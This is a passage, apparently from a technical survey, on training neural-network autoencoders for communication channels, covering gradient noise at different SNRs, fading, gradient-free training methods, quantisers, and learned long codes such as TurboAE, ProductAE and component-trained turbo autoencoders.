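Restarts are practical for a small system, and Foschini and colleagues found their best constellations this way. However, restarts scale poorly. Safran and Shamir's success rate fell from 99.7% with 6 units to 6% with 20, and if learned codes showed a similar decline, they would soon need too many restarts to be practical. Restarts also do not address other causes of failure, so they may not help when joint training of a longer learned code such as TurboAE stalls.

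A designer also has to recognise the best run. For a (7,4) code, this means comparing 120 pairs of codewords and keeping a run with minimum distance 3. For a constellation, the gradient search over the points takes much less compute than training and can provide both a benchmark and a starting point for the autoencoder. With 100-bit messages, there are far too many pairs of codewords to compare, so the remaining check is to simulate the BLER at the SNRs the system will meet in service, not only at the training SNR.

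## What does a noisy channel do to the transmitter's gradient?

The transmitter's gradient starts as $p-\mathbf{1}_s$, the difference between the receiver's probabilities and the correct answer. An AWGN channel passes the gradient back unchanged, so noise harms the gradient through this difference, which is almost always zero when there is too little noise and mostly random when there is too much. Fading also changes the gradient on its way back through the channel.

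### Rare errors at high SNR

Engineers often state the noise level as $E_b/N_0$, the energy per bit divided by the noise power density. For BPSK symbols of $\pm1$, an $E_b/N_0$ of 10 dB means Gaussian noise with variance 0.05. The receiver gets a bit wrong if the noise exceeds 4.47 standard deviations in the wrong direction, so

$$\text{BER} = Q\!\left(\sqrt{2E_b/N_0}\right) = Q(4.47) \approx 0.000004,$$

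where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $z$. A batch of 256 bits contains an error with a probability of about 0.001.

Correctly received bits also contribute to the gradient, but very little unless they arrive close to the decision threshold. In the toy system with transmit gain $a$ and receive gain $b$, the slope of one bit's loss with respect to $a$ is $-b(1-p_s)$. At $a=1$ and this noise level, the ideal $b$ is 40. A bit that arrives at exactly its sent value then has $1-p_s=e^{-40}$, about $4\times10^{-18}$, and only about one bit in 26,000 has $1-p_s$ above 0.01.

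Suppose the receiver's probabilities are accurate, and it gives the less likely symbol probability $r$. Then $1-p_s$ equals $r$ with probability $1-r$, and $1-r$ with probability $r$. Its mean is $2r(1-r)$ and its mean square is $r(1-r)$, half the mean. If $q$ is the mean of $1-p_s$ over all bits, a usable gradient needs about $1/(2q)-1$ bits, the number at which the random error of the averaged slope falls to the size of the slope itself.

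| $E_b/N_0$ | BER | Chance of an error among 256 bits | Average slope for $a$ | Bits until random error equals the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 0.079 | almost certain | 0.46 | 3 |
| 5 dB | 0.0060 | 78% | 0.115 | 54 |
| 10 dB | 0.0000039 | 0.1% | 0.00024 | 83,000 |

The same happens to the distance between neighbouring points in a larger constellation. Once a design separates its messages well at the training noise level, its loss is barely higher than that of a better design. This problem arises late in training, because an untrained receiver makes many errors at any SNR. NVIDIA's tutorial avoids it by training the 64-point constellation without the error-correcting code that the finished link uses. At the training levels of 4 to 8 dB, the unprotected bits contain many errors. With the code, the finished link gets only about one bit in 4,500 wrong at 6 dB, and fewer at higher levels.

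### Noise at low SNR

Low SNR affects the receiver first. When the receiver starts at $b=0$, the slope of one bit's loss with respect to $b$ is $-(a+w)/2$, which has mean $-a/2$ and standard deviation $\sigma/2$. Averaging the slope over $\sigma^2/a^2$ bits reduces its standard deviation to the size of its mean. At $a=1$ that takes 50 bits at $-20$ dB and 500 at $-30$ dB. The transmitter's slope is proportional to $b$, so it stays near zero until the receiver has found a useful $b$.

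In *Data-Rate Driven Transmission Strategies for Deep Learning Based Communication Systems*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) trained a system with eight messages and seven channel uses at several SNRs, in batches of 45. At $-30$ dB the loss did not converge within 150 passes through the data. They first concluded that low training SNRs produce the best systems, and that $-20$ dB was the best of those tested. A later correction withdrew this conclusion. The normalisation layer had not kept its trained values during testing, so the transmitter exceeded its power limit and the results violated a theoretical bound on error rates. With the power fixed, training at 0, 10, 20 or 30 dB gave similar BLERs, and training at $-10$ dB failed with a BLER of about 0.4. Guessing among eight messages would give 0.875, so that system had learned something. An error rate near 0.4 would result if the eight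 messages shared only five distinct signals.

Liu and colleagues saw such a merger in the 0 dB system mentioned earlier, which put eight points on a line. Two of the points almost coincided, and runs from different starting weights gave the same pattern. No constellation could have delivered eight messages reliably at this noise level. If 0 dB means equal signal and noise power over the two dimensions, the channel can carry at most $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit per use, and eight messages need three. But a line is not the best design for this much noise, so the noise does not explain the collapse in that way. Signals on a line can convey at most $\tfrac12\log_2 3\approx0.79$ bits, while putting the eight messages in pairs on the corners of a square conveys about 0.97.

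Liu and colleagues also found that the transmitter's weights kept growing at 0 dB but levelled off at 25 dB, after about 40,000 passes. They call this an exploding gradient, although they plotted the weights and not the gradients. The power normalisation offers another explanation. Doubling the weights $w$ of the transmitter's last layer leaves the normalised signal unchanged, so the gradient has no component along $w$, and a step of plain gradient descent gives

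$$\|w-\eta\nabla L\|^2 = \|w\|^2+\eta^2\|\nabla L\|^2.$$

Every step increases the norm of the weights. At 0 dB the receiver keeps making errors, so the norm keeps growing, but at 25 dB both the errors and the growth fade once the receiver can separate the messages. As the norm grows, a step of the same length turns the weights by a smaller angle, which could also freeze a poor constellation. Adam follows this equation only roughly. Plotting the size of the gradient would show which explanation is right.

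### Does a channel layer rule out fast convergence?

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect trouble on any noisy channel. They start from proofs by Simon Du and co-authors that gradient descent quickly fits the training data if every layer of a network is wide enough. Let $e_k$ list the network's remaining errors on the training examples after $k$ steps. With squared error,

$$e_{k+1} = (I-\eta G_k)\,e_k,$$

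where each entry of the matrix $G_k$ measures how strongly a step that corrects one example also changes the output for another. In a very wide network $G_k$ hardly changes during training. If its smallest eigenvalue is positive, every component of the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. Liu and colleagues argue that a channel layer breaks the layer-by-layer calculation behind this result, so the smallest eigenvalue may be zero. Fading makes matters worse, they argue, because its random gains disturb all later layers at every step, and the width needed to absorb a disturbance grows exponentially with depth.

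This shows that a guarantee no longer holds, but it does not show that training must be slow. It is also doubtful that noise removes the guarantee. $G_k$ is a sum of one matrix per layer, none of which can have a negative eigenvalue. If we drew the noise once and kept it fixed, the receiver alone would be an ordinary wide classifier with a fixed set of noisy inputs. Its layers could give $G_k$ a positive smallest eigenvalue, and the transmitter's layers could not reduce it. In actual training the noise is new at every step, so there is no fixed data set to fit. Even an ideal receiver cannot then reach zero loss, so the theorem's conclusion could not hold anyway.

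Even without noise, the proofs do not cover the experiments, because they require every layer to be wide and the transmitter's last layer outputs only two or three numbers. Practical systems also do not behave as the argument suggests. In NVIDIA's AWGN run, most of the drop in loss happened within 200 steps.

### Fading and what the receiver knows

In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues used Rayleigh fading at 25 dB, again with eight messages in two dimensions. The transmitter's weights kept growing, and four signal points ended up on top of one another. They conclude that autoencoders "cannot work properly in fading channels".

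Their fading model makes the task close to impossible for any receiver. It multiplies the real and imaginary parts of the signal by independent zero-mean Gaussian gains that the receiver does not know. Since a gain of $h$ is as likely as $-h$, the points $(x_1,x_2)$ and $(-x_1,x_2)$ produce received signals with exactly the same distribution. The transmitter can therefore use only the magnitudes of its two numbers, and the random gains distort those too. If one component is either off or on, with the on level 25 dB above the noise, the best possible receiver still confuses the two about 6% of the time, because a small gain can make "on" look like "off". Eight messages need finer distinctions than this, so merging points may be a reasonable response and not a failure of gradient descent.

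On real links, the gain usually stays the same for several symbols, so the receiver can estimate it. Ait Aoudia and Hoydis (2018), in *Model-free Training of End-to-end Communication Systems*, trained systems with 256 messages over five uses of a Rayleigh block fading channel, which behaves this way. One version sent a pilot symbol in the first use. The other had no pilot, but its receiver began with layers that estimate the gain from the received signal and divide it out. Both versions reached the same BLER, which was lower than that of a standard four-point modulation (QPSK) and of a nearly optimal packing of 256 points in eight dimensions, each sent with its own pilot.

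The version without a pilot learned to create its own. In a smaller system with eight messages and two channel uses, the points for the first use were not centred on zero, so every message carried a common offset from which the receiver could estimate the gain. A receiver without the gain-estimating layers performed poorly. Autoencoders therefore fail under fading if the receiver has no way to estimate the gain or if its structure makes the gain hard to use, but not in every case.

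Fading also adds randomness to the gradient, because backpropagation multiplies the transmitter's gradient by the channel gain. Ait Aoudia and Hoydis first gave this as the reason their training method, which avoids the multiplication, learned faster than backpropagation on fading channels. In their longer paper, they gave both methods the same number of gradient steps, and backpropagation was faster on both AWGN and fading channels. The earlier result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of fading or about curvature.

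### Training without the channel's gradient

Backpropagation can't differentiate through a physical channel because there is no formula for it, and some hardware, such as converters that round a voltage to a fixed set of levels, has no useful gradient. Ait Aoudia and Hoydis train the transmitter without this gradient. The transmitter adds a small random perturbation to its signal, the receiver sends back the resulting loss, and the transmitter learns which perturbations helped. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores for its actions.

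Take a single transmitted number $x$. The transmitter sends $x+u$, where $u$ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\delta$, and $\pi$ is the density of the number sent. Only $\pi$ depends on $x$, so the slope of the average loss is

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell] = \int \ell\,\frac{d\pi}{dx} = \int \ell\,\pi\,\frac{d\log\pi}{dx} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\ell\,\frac{u}{\delta^2}\right].$$

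The last step uses $\log\pi = -u^2/(2\delta^2)$ plus a constant, where $u$ is the number sent minus $x$. The transmitter has $u$ and $\delta$, and the receiver sends back $\ell$, so the estimate doesn't require a model of the channel. The transmitter then multiplies the estimate by the derivatives of its output with respect to its weights, which it can compute exactly.

Training alternates between the receiver and the transmitter. In the simulations, the receiver takes ten ordinary gradient steps with the transmitter frozen, then the transmitter takes ten steps with the receiver frozen. Both generate the same pseudo-random messages from a shared seed, so the receiver has the correct messages to train on. They also need a working return link during training.

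On average, the estimate equals the exact slope of a slightly different loss, the one the transmitter would have with extra noise of size $\delta$. If $\ell$ is smooth, the bias is about $\tfrac12\delta^2\ell'''$, and Ait Aoudia and Hoydis prove under regularity conditions that it vanishes as $\delta$ goes to zero. But a small $\delta$ makes the estimate very noisy.

### How noisy the estimate is

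Suppose that near $x$ the loss is $\ell = c + gu + e$, where $g$ is the slope we want and $e$ is the part that varies with channel noise, with variance $v$. The variance of one sample is then

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\ell\,\frac{u}{\delta^2}\right) = \frac{c^2+v}{\delta^2}+2g^2.$$

If we assume a typical loss of $c=1$, a perturbation size of $\delta=0.1$ and a slope of $g=0.1$, and ignore $v$ for now, each sample has a standard deviation of about 10, a hundred times the slope. Averaging 10,000 samples reduces the random error to 0.1, the same size as the slope, and averaging 40,000 reduces it to 0.05.

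Most of this error comes from $c$, which doesn't affect the slope. Since $u$ averages zero, the transmitter can subtract a constant baseline from every loss without changing the average estimate. In the example, a baseline equal to $c$ lowers the standard deviation from 10 to 0.14, so two samples would be enough. Channel noise makes the baseline less effective in practice. If the loss varies with standard deviation 0.3 around its average, the estimate from one sample has a standard deviation of 3, and the transmitter needs about 900 samples. That is still far fewer than it needs without a baseline, but neither the algorithm of Ait Aoudia and Hoydis nor the code in NVIDIA's tutorial includes one.

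The same formula explains a result that surprised Ait Aoudia and Hoydis. They added noise to the losses on the return link and saw no increase in BLER as long as the link's SNR was above 6 dB. This noise only adds to $v$. At 6 dB its variance is a quarter of the average squared loss, so without a baseline it raises the variance of the estimate by just 25%.

Longer signals are a harder problem. With $n$ transmitted numbers and a vector of slopes $g$, the variances of all the estimates add up to

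$$\frac{n(c^2+v)}{\delta^2}+(n+1)\,\|g\|^2.$$

For a signal of $n$ numbers, the random part of a one-sample gradient estimate has $n+1$ times the power of the useful part, even with a perfect baseline and no channel noise. A signal of a thousand numbers therefore needs about a thousand samples to make the two parts equal in power. Ait Aoudia and Hoydis report that the method does not scale with the number of channel uses. When they sent images over ten complex channel uses, the transmitter needed larger batches than the receiver.

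On short signals, the alternating method works as well as backpropagation. NVIDIA's tutorial uses both to train the same 64-point constellation, starting from standard 64-QAM. Backpropagation took 10,000 steps. The alternating method took 80,000, made up of 7,000 rounds of ten receiver steps and one transmitter step, then 3,000 more receiver steps. At an $E_b/N_0$ of 6 dB, the BLER was 0.0148 with backpropagation, 0.0144 with the alternating method and 0.117 with 64-QAM.

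Ait Aoudia and Hoydis also trained over real channels, with a software-defined radio as both transmitter and receiver. Over a coaxial cable, the loss fell by three orders of magnitude within a few hundred iterations, which took minutes. The learned system outperformed QPSK over the cable and over the air. It also beat the dense packing over the cable, but over the air it did so only when a pilot corrected the signal before it reached the receiver network. Real channels change slowly compared with the computer, so each training batch contains only a few values of the fading gain. A system that has to cope with many values therefore learns slowly or not at all.

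### Perturbed weights, Kalman filters and learned channels

An older method, simultaneous perturbation, changes all the transmitter's weights at once by small random amounts, measures the loss for that change and for its opposite, and steps in the better direction. Its random error grows with the number of weights rather than the number of transmitted values, which is a serious disadvantage for the image transmitter above, with its twenty real outputs and more than ten thousand weights. In a small regression test by Ait Aoudia and Hoydis, the variance of this estimate grew linearly with the number of weights, while the variance of the policy gradient estimate derived above was much lower and did not grow.

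Jovanovic, Yankov and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-free training of autoencoders for non-differentiable communication channels*, train without gradients. They treat the weights of both networks as an unknown state and estimate it with a cubature Kalman filter, a method for tracking hidden quantities from noisy measurements. Each step computes the loss at twice as many weight settings as there are weights, then uses the results to update the weights. On AWGN and on a simplified fibre channel, the learned constellations came within about 0.01 bits per symbol of those from backpropagation.

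They then tried a link with a step that backpropagation cannot handle. The receiver corrects the signal's phase by testing 36 rotations and keeping the one that brings the received points closest to the constellation, and this selection is not differentiable. The learned 64-point constellation carried about 0.45 bits per symbol more than 64-QAM at an SNR of 15 dB and 0.08 more at 20 dB, mostly because the phase correction failed less often. When they used a simpler, less accurate correction, the gain was about 0.7 bits per symbol at 17 dB.

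This method needs too much computation and memory for large networks. For 64 points the two networks have 2,336 weights, so every step evaluates 4,672 versions of the system. With 2,048 symbols in a batch, that is about 9.6 million symbols per step. The filter also stores a table of 2,336 by 2,336 entries. For a network of a million weights, the table would have a trillion entries.

Another approach is to learn the channel first. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator to produce realistic channel outputs, while a second network is trained to distinguish them from measured ones. The generator is a neural network, so gradients can pass through it to the transmitter. Ahmad and Shin (2022), in *Channel Model for End-to-End Learning of Communications Systems*, say the GAN's main drawback is the number of samples it needs for a good approximation. Jovanovic and colleagues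 add that it needs new measurements at every step of the autoencoder's training, because the transmitter's signals keep changing.

A generator can also match the outputs well but have the wrong slopes. Suppose the true channel passes a value unchanged, and the generator adds a ripple of amplitude 0.01 that repeats every 0.05. This error of at most 0.01 would be hard to notice under the channel noise. But the ripple's slope reaches $2\pi\times0.01/0.05\approx1.26$, more than the true slope of 1, so in places the transmitter's gradient would point the wrong way. The generator's smoothness therefore matters as much as the realism of its samples, and a test that only compares samples does not check smoothness.

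Ahmad and Shin also describe the simplest workaround, which is to train both networks on a simulated channel and then retrain only the receiver on the real one. This needs few measurements, but the transmitter's signals remain optimized for the simulated channel.

| Method | What it needs from the channel | What drives the cost up |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | a formula with slopes | rare errors at high SNR, random gains under fading |
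| Policy gradient | a loss for each perturbed signal | number of transmitted values |
| Simultaneous perturbation | a loss for each set of weights | number of transmitter weights |
| Cubature Kalman filter | losses for many sets of weights | number of weights in both networks |
| Learned channel model | many input-output pairs | accuracy of the model's slopes |

### Quantisers

A quantiser rounds its input to one of a few levels. Its slope is zero except at the jumps, so backpropagation through it gives the transmitter a zero gradient. Whether a true gradient exists depends on where the quantiser is.

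If the quantiser comes after the noise, as in a receiver that keeps only the sign of each sample, the noise smooths the jump. For an input $x$ and noise with standard deviation 0.5, the average sign has a slope of about 1.6 at $x=0$, although the slope is zero for each individual noise value. The average loss then has a usable gradient, which the policy gradient estimates using only measured losses.

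A quantiser in the transmitter acts before the channel noise, so the noise doesn't smooth its steps and the average loss jumps. Only the perturbation smooths these jumps, so $\delta$ has to be large enough to cross the rounding thresholds. With levels 0.25 apart and a value midway between two thresholds, a perturbation with standard deviation 0.02 practically never changes the output, while one with standard deviation 0.1 does so about a fifth of the time. Ait Aoudia and Hoydis describe guarantees for channels without a derivative as an open problem.

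In Ninkovic and Vukobratovic's system for binary codes, the transmitter stops learning once rounding begins. Perturbing the values before rounding would let it keep learning, and the variance of the gradient estimate would be manageable because each message has only seven transmitted values.

### Choosing the training SNR

The calculations above suggest training at an SNR low enough that every batch contains many errors, but high enough for the receiver to learn what the signals mean. For a batch of $B$ bits, $Bq$ should be well above one half, where $q$ is again the average of $1-p_s$. Ait Aoudia and Hoydis trained at 10 dB on AWGN and 20 dB on fading channels. Above 20 dB, the fading systems no longer improved as expected. For the version without a separate pilot, Ait Aoudia and Hoydis attribute this to a residual error in the gain estimate, which matters only when the noise is weaker than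 in training.

When training covers a range of SNRs, the noisiest examples dominate the transmitter's gradient. Suppose a third of the bits in a batch have an $E_b/N_0$ of 0 dB, a third 5 dB and a third 10 dB, and the receiver uses the ideal gain for each. By the average slopes in the first table, the 0 dB bits supply 80% of the transmitter's gradient and the 10 dB bits 0.04%. This fits the loss curves of Chen and colleagues, in which a mixture of five SNRs from $-20$ to 20 dB had a loss similar to that of training at $-10$ dB alone. A range is therefore useful mainly for the receiver, which has to work at every noise level that occurs in use. NVIDIA's receiver gets the noise level as an additional input for this purpose, and the tutorial keeps the range narrow.

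Training separately for each SNR gives the best result at that SNR but requires many systems. Jovanovic and colleagues trained constellations this way, then tested each one at other noise levels on the link with phase correction. The constellation trained at 18 dB lost less than 1% of its information rate between 17 and 20 dB but performed considerably worse below 17 dB.

The best training SNR also depends on what follows the receiver. When Jovanovic and colleagues trained on an AWGN channel at 18 dB, some constellation points ended up very close together. This did not reduce the information rate, because an outer code can correct the occasional confusion between neighbours. Without such a code, confusion between these points would cause most of the errors as the noise falls, and a constellation trained for widely spaced points would do better. The transmitter and receiver can also train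 at different noise levels, as they do in TurboAE, a learned code for longer messages.

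## Which training methods work for longer codes?

Each of the (7,4) autoencoder's 16 messages appears thousands of times during training. When a network encodes 100 bits at once, most of the possible messages never appear in training, so the network has to learn a general encoding rule. The methods that have worked build the structure of a known code into the networks. They also train the encoder (the transmitter's coding network) and the decoder (its counterpart in the receiver) in turns or in separate parts.

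### Why length is the hard case

A message of $k$ bits has $2^k$ possible values, which is about $1.3\times10^{30}$ at $k=100$. Even a long training run covers only about a billion of them.

Long blocks are worth the training difficulty because noise averaged over many symbols stays close to its expected level. If every message bit influences symbols all over the block, the decoder can recover from a run of very noisy symbols. A code in which each symbol depends only on a few neighbouring bits gains little from a longer block.

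Fully connected networks work poorly for longer codes. *LEARN Codes* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) trained fully connected encoders and decoders at a rate of 1/2. With 4 message bits, they did about as well as recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every position in a sequence. With 100 bits, their BER was worse than that of a code that sends each bit twice. On an AWGN channel, two copies of a bit are exactly as reliable as one copy with twice the energy, so the fully connected networks did worse than no code at all for the same energy per message bit.

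The recurrent networks generalised better because sharing weights leaves far fewer parameters to learn. With careful training, they beat tail-biting convolutional codes, which compute check bits as parities over a sliding window and are a strong classical choice for short blocks. But they learn mainly local dependence, so they still fell well short of the codes used in mobile networks.

### How TurboAE mixes distant bits

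*Turbo Autoencoder* (Jiang, Kannan and colleagues, 2019) took the missing long-range structure from turbo codes, which Berrou and colleagues introduced in 1993. A turbo code encodes the message twice, once in its original order and once after shuffling it with an interleaver, a fixed permutation known to both transmitter and receiver.

TurboAE sends 100 message bits as 300 symbols, a code rate of 1/3. Three small convolutional networks produce 100 symbols each. The first two receive the message in its original order, and the third receives the interleaved message. Each symbol depends on a window of at most nine bits.

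The interleaver matters most when two messages differ in neighbouring bits. In the first two streams, the effects of those bits overlap and may partly cancel, which brings the signals closer together. In the third stream, the interleaver usually moves them far apart, so their effects cannot cancel. Without the interleaver, TurboAE performed much worse.

In TurboAE's decoder, one network estimates each message bit from the first two received streams. A second network takes these estimates in interleaved order, combines them with the third stream and passes its own estimates back to the first. The decoder repeats this exchange six times with separate weights each time, so it is a chain of twelve networks with about 2.45 million weights, compared with about 150,000 in the encoder. Residual connections help the gradient pass back through the chain.

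### The training recipe

Every epoch uses new random messages and new noise, and training runs for 800 epochs:

1. The encoder takes 100 gradient steps with the decoder frozen. The noise level is the one at which the system will be tested.
2. The decoder takes 500 steps with the encoder frozen. Its noise level varies at random between SNRs of $-1.5$ and 2 dB.
3. The batch starts at 500 messages and doubles whenever the test loss has not improved for 20 epochs, up to 2,000. After that, the learning rate falls in steps from 0.0001 to 0.000001.

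This adds up to 480,000 steps and between 240 and 960 million messages. According to Jiang and colleagues, 400 epochs take a day on a single graphics card of the time.

Some radios can send only $+1$ and $-1$, so the encoder has to round its output, and rounding blocks the gradient. The straight-through estimator avoids this by treating the rounding step as if it had a slope of 1 for values between $-1$ and $1$, but only during the backward pass. Training with this estimator from the start failed to find a good encoder. When the encoder was first trained with continuous outputs and the rounding was added afterward, the binary version matched a turbo code's performance within another 100 epochs.

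### Why does joint training stall?

Jiang and colleagues report that training tends to get stuck in a local optimum when both networks are updated at the same time. *LEARN Codes* describes the same behaviour as saddle points in one place and as a local optimum in another. The evidence is a loss curve that stays flat, which a plateau would also produce.

No small change to either network lowers the joint loss at a true local optimum, so alternating training could not leave one either. It could only avoid one by taking a different path. Its success therefore does not confirm that joint training gets stuck in local optima.

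Some published results suggest that training hit plateaus. In *LEARN Codes*, Jiang and colleagues trained four combinations of network sizes for 120 epochs. Two reached a loss of about 0.18, but the other two ended at 0.64 and 0.69. A loss of 0.69 is about the same as random guessing, so that run had learned almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the decoder needs to be larger than the encoder, but the run that ended at 0.64 had the largest decoder relative to its encoder. TurboAE's loss also sometimes stayed flat for more than 20 epochs before falling again.

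There are two reasons why the encoder may get a poor gradient. The first is channel noise $z$. Jiang and colleagues approximate the decoder's slope at the received signal as

$$g'(x+z)\approx g'(x)+z\,g''(x),$$

and argue that a large batch averages the second term away. This is not quite right, because the decoder's error also depends on $z$, so the product of the two need not average to zero. But the random part of the gradient does shrink with the square root of the batch size, and going from 500 to 2,000 messages halves it. Large batches also contain more of the rare errors that the gradient depends on at high SNR.

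The second reason is an untrained decoder. Devroye, Mulgund and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes*, split the loss into two parts:

$$L=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(H(U_i\mid Y)+\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(P(U_i\mid Y)\,\|\,g_i(Y)\big)\big]\Big).$$

Here $H(U_i\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about message bit $i$ that remains even with the best possible decoder, and it depends only on the encoder. The second part, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the actual decoder's probabilities are from the ideal ones. When the decoder is poor, part of the encoder's gradient goes into producing signals that this decoder misreads less, which does not necessarily improve the code. With an ideal decoder, the second part and its gradient are both zero, so the encoder's gradient is exactly the gradient of the best achievable loss. This is why the decoder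 gets five training steps for every encoder step.

Devroye and colleagues tested the idea by training an encoder with an exact decoder. An exact decoder has to consider every message, so they used 16 bits, or 65,536 messages. The encoder converged in about 200 steps. They then froze it and trained a neural decoder for 100 bits. Training took 300,500 steps in total, compared with 480,000 for TurboAE. The result was slightly worse than TurboAE above an SNR of 1 dB, and over several runs they found no encoder as good as TurboAE's. They suggest that the short training length or local optima may be the cause.

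### Where TurboAE matched classical codes

At 100 message bits and low SNR, TurboAE's BER was similar to or lower than that of turbo, polar and low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which are used in 4G and 5G. Above about 2 dB, where the BER is below one in 100,000, TurboAE had a higher BER than LDPC and polar codes. The reported curve is the best of several systems, each trained at a different noise level.

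The binary TurboAE had a lower BER than the turbo code at every SNR tested but a higher BLER. The training loss averages over bits, so it does not specifically favour error-free blocks. Suppose one decoder leaves a single wrong bit in 20% of its 100-bit blocks, and another leaves 40 wrong bits in 1% of them. The first has a BER of 0.2% and a BLER of 20%, while the second has a BER of 0.4% and a BLER of 1%.

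Length was the other weakness. At 1,000 bits TurboAE remained worse than a turbo code, even after further training at that length. Jiang and colleagues blame memory limits and the difficulty of training, but the architecture also sets a limit. In the binary version, Devroye and colleagues found that each symbol depends on at most five message bits, and in one stream on only four. Flipping one message bit therefore changes at most $5+4+5=14$ symbols, however long the block is. Even a decoder that knew all the other message bits would get this one wrong with a probability of at least

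$$Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{14}}{\sigma}\right)\approx 1.2\times10^{-6}$$

at an SNR of 2 dB. This is far better than the 1.5% of a code that repeats each bit three times, but it does not improve with length. The encoders inside a turbo code are recursive, which means that they feed their past outputs back in, so one flipped bit can change check bits all the way to the end of the block.

### Large codes from small ones

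Another way to build longer codes is to combine short ones. A product code arranges $k_1k_2$ message bits in a grid and encodes every row with one code and then every column with another. The minimum distances multiply, so two (7,4) Hamming codes give a (49,16) code with a minimum distance of 9.

*ProductAE* (Jamali, Saber and colleagues, 2023) replaces the row and column encoders with small fully connected networks. One version sends 100 bits in 300 symbols. The first network turns each row of 10 bits into 15 numbers, and the second turns each column of 10 numbers into 20. The row encoder has only 1,024 possible inputs, so training covers all of them many times. Because the networks are nonlinear, the rule about minimum distances is no longer guaranteed to hold. The decoder is iterative, as in TurboAE, and alternates between columns and rows.

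Jamali and colleagues used the same schedule of 100 encoder steps and 500 decoder steps, with batches of at least 5,000. Once the loss stopped improving, they switched to much larger batches, in one case 45,000, by adding up gradients from smaller batches before each step. The decoder starts with the columns, when the signal is noisiest, and giving them the stronger code worked much better than giving it to the rows.

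At 100 message bits, ProductAE needed about 0.35 dB less SNR than an LDPC code and 0.45 dB less than a polar code with list decoding to reach a BER of one in 10,000. At 300 bits and a BER of one in 100,000, it gained about 1.5 dB over a polar code with successive cancellation, a simpler decoder that decides one bit at a time. ProductAE's gain over a polar code with that decoder was more than 1.5 dB at 100 bits, so its gain over one with list decoding at 300 bits would probably be much smaller than 1.5 dB.

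Jamali and colleagues also tried training the decoder in stages, each time updating only the pair of networks used in one decoding iteration and freezing the rest. This was much worse than training the whole decoder together, even with four times as many decoder steps, so updating one part at a time does not always help. They still trained every part on the final loss, so each part's gradient depended on all the frozen parts.

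### Training the parts in isolation

Component training trains each part with its own loss. *Component Training of Turbo Autoencoders* (Clausius, Geiselhart and ten Brink, 2023) applies it to a serial version of TurboAE. An outer encoder turns $k$ message bits into $2k$ coded bits, an interleaver shuffles them, and an inner encoder turns each coded bit into one symbol. In the receiver, an inner and an outer decoder exchange estimates.

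Each decoder's input includes the other's estimates, so training one in isolation needs a substitute for the other. Clausius and colleagues generate the substitute at random. A decoder expresses its belief about a bit $u$ as a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the odds that $u=1$. The artificial ratios follow

$$L\sim\mathcal N\big((2u-1)\mu,\;2\mu\big),$$

a Gaussian whose variance is twice the size of its mean, as for a single $\pm1$ symbol received over an AWGN channel. The number $\mu$ sets the quality of the estimates. With $\mu=0$ they carry no information, and with $\mu=8$ their sign is wrong about 2% of the time. This method, training with Gaussian priors, needs only one decoding iteration per step. Ordinary training has to pass the gradient back through every iteration, so its cost grows in proportion to their number.

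Two parts that are good on their own may still work badly together. To match them, Clausius and colleagues use a tool from classical code design, the extrinsic information transfer (EXIT) chart. For each decoder, the chart plots how much information about the coded bits comes out against how much goes in, from 0 (nothing known) to 1 (everything known). Each decoder first subtracts from its output what it received from the other, so that only new information counts.

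Suppose the outer decoder turns an input of $b$ into an output of $b^2$, and the inner decoder turns $a$ into $0.5+0.45a$. If the inner decoder starts with an input of 0, it outputs 0.5. The outer decoder's successive outputs are then 0.25, 0.38 and 0.45, and they never rise above 0.58, where the two curves cross. With a better inner decoder that gives $0.6+0.4a$, the outputs are 0.36, 0.55, 0.67 and so on, rising to 1. A designer can therefore predict from the two curves whether decoding will succeed, without simulating the combined system. The prediction assumes that the estimates the decoders exchange are independent, which is a good approximation only for long blocks.

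Clausius and colleagues first trained the outer part to perform as well as possible, then shaped the inner part to fit it. They began training the inner part with good artificial estimates. Later, they withheld the estimates from about 8% of each batch so that the decoder could also start without them. Withholding them from a smaller share made the inner curve steeper, which tended to improve the BLER but worsen the BER.

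Clausius and colleagues trained the parts at 64 message bits and then used them, without further training, to send 800 bits in 1,600 symbols and 1,024 bits in 2,048 symbols. At low SNR the system was about 0.1 dB behind the turbo code of the 4G mobile standard (LTE). At higher SNR the two curves cross just short of 1, which gave the system an error floor, a level below which the error rate barely falls. According to the paper, no autoencoder had come close to classical codes at this length before.

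At 64 bits, component training gave a slightly lower BLER than ordinary training in far fewer epochs. It reached the reported performance in every run, while the result for ordinary training was the best of many runs. This suggests that the starting weights determine whether ordinary training succeeds, although the paper does not give the spread of results. The drawback of component training is that the parts are never trained on the correlated estimates that short blocks produce, so they cannot learn to compensate for them.

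They also compressed the two encoders from about 400,000 weights to 148, without loss, by training a small network to imitate the large one. They argue that a small network can represent the solution, but gradient descent cannot find it when training that network directly. This would fit the ReLU experiments in which extra units removed poor local optima.

Training components separately can fail because a part may have nothing useful to learn on its own. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) constructs a parity task in which no single layer can represent the answer and training layer by layer produces a gradient of exactly zero, but end-to-end training solved the task in small experiments. The turbo structure avoids this problem because each part is a small code that can be evaluated on its own.

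### Does the parity theorem apply to codes?

Classical linear codes consist of parities, which gradient descent can find extremely hard to learn. However, the argument of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is about learning a target parity drawn at random from a huge set. A jointly trained encoder has no such target and can use any code that the decoder can decode. No published theorem appears to address whether gradient descent can find good codes in this setting.

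The theorem seems to apply to part of the problem, though this is an inference, not a published result. Suppose we freeze the encoder as a random invertible scrambler that turns 30 message bits into 30 parities of those bits. Each message bit is then a parity of about half of the received bits. Learning to decode is the task in the theorem, and the decoder's gradient would be almost the same for every scrambler, so giving the decoder more steps per epoch would hardly help. A randomly chosen code that mixes the whole block can therefore be a very bad starting point for alternating training.

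TurboAE avoids the difficulty because its learned functions are local. A window of five bits has only 32 parities, so the exponential factor in the theorem is small, and the interleaver mixes information across the block. ProductAE has the same advantage because its learned functions act on short rows and columns.

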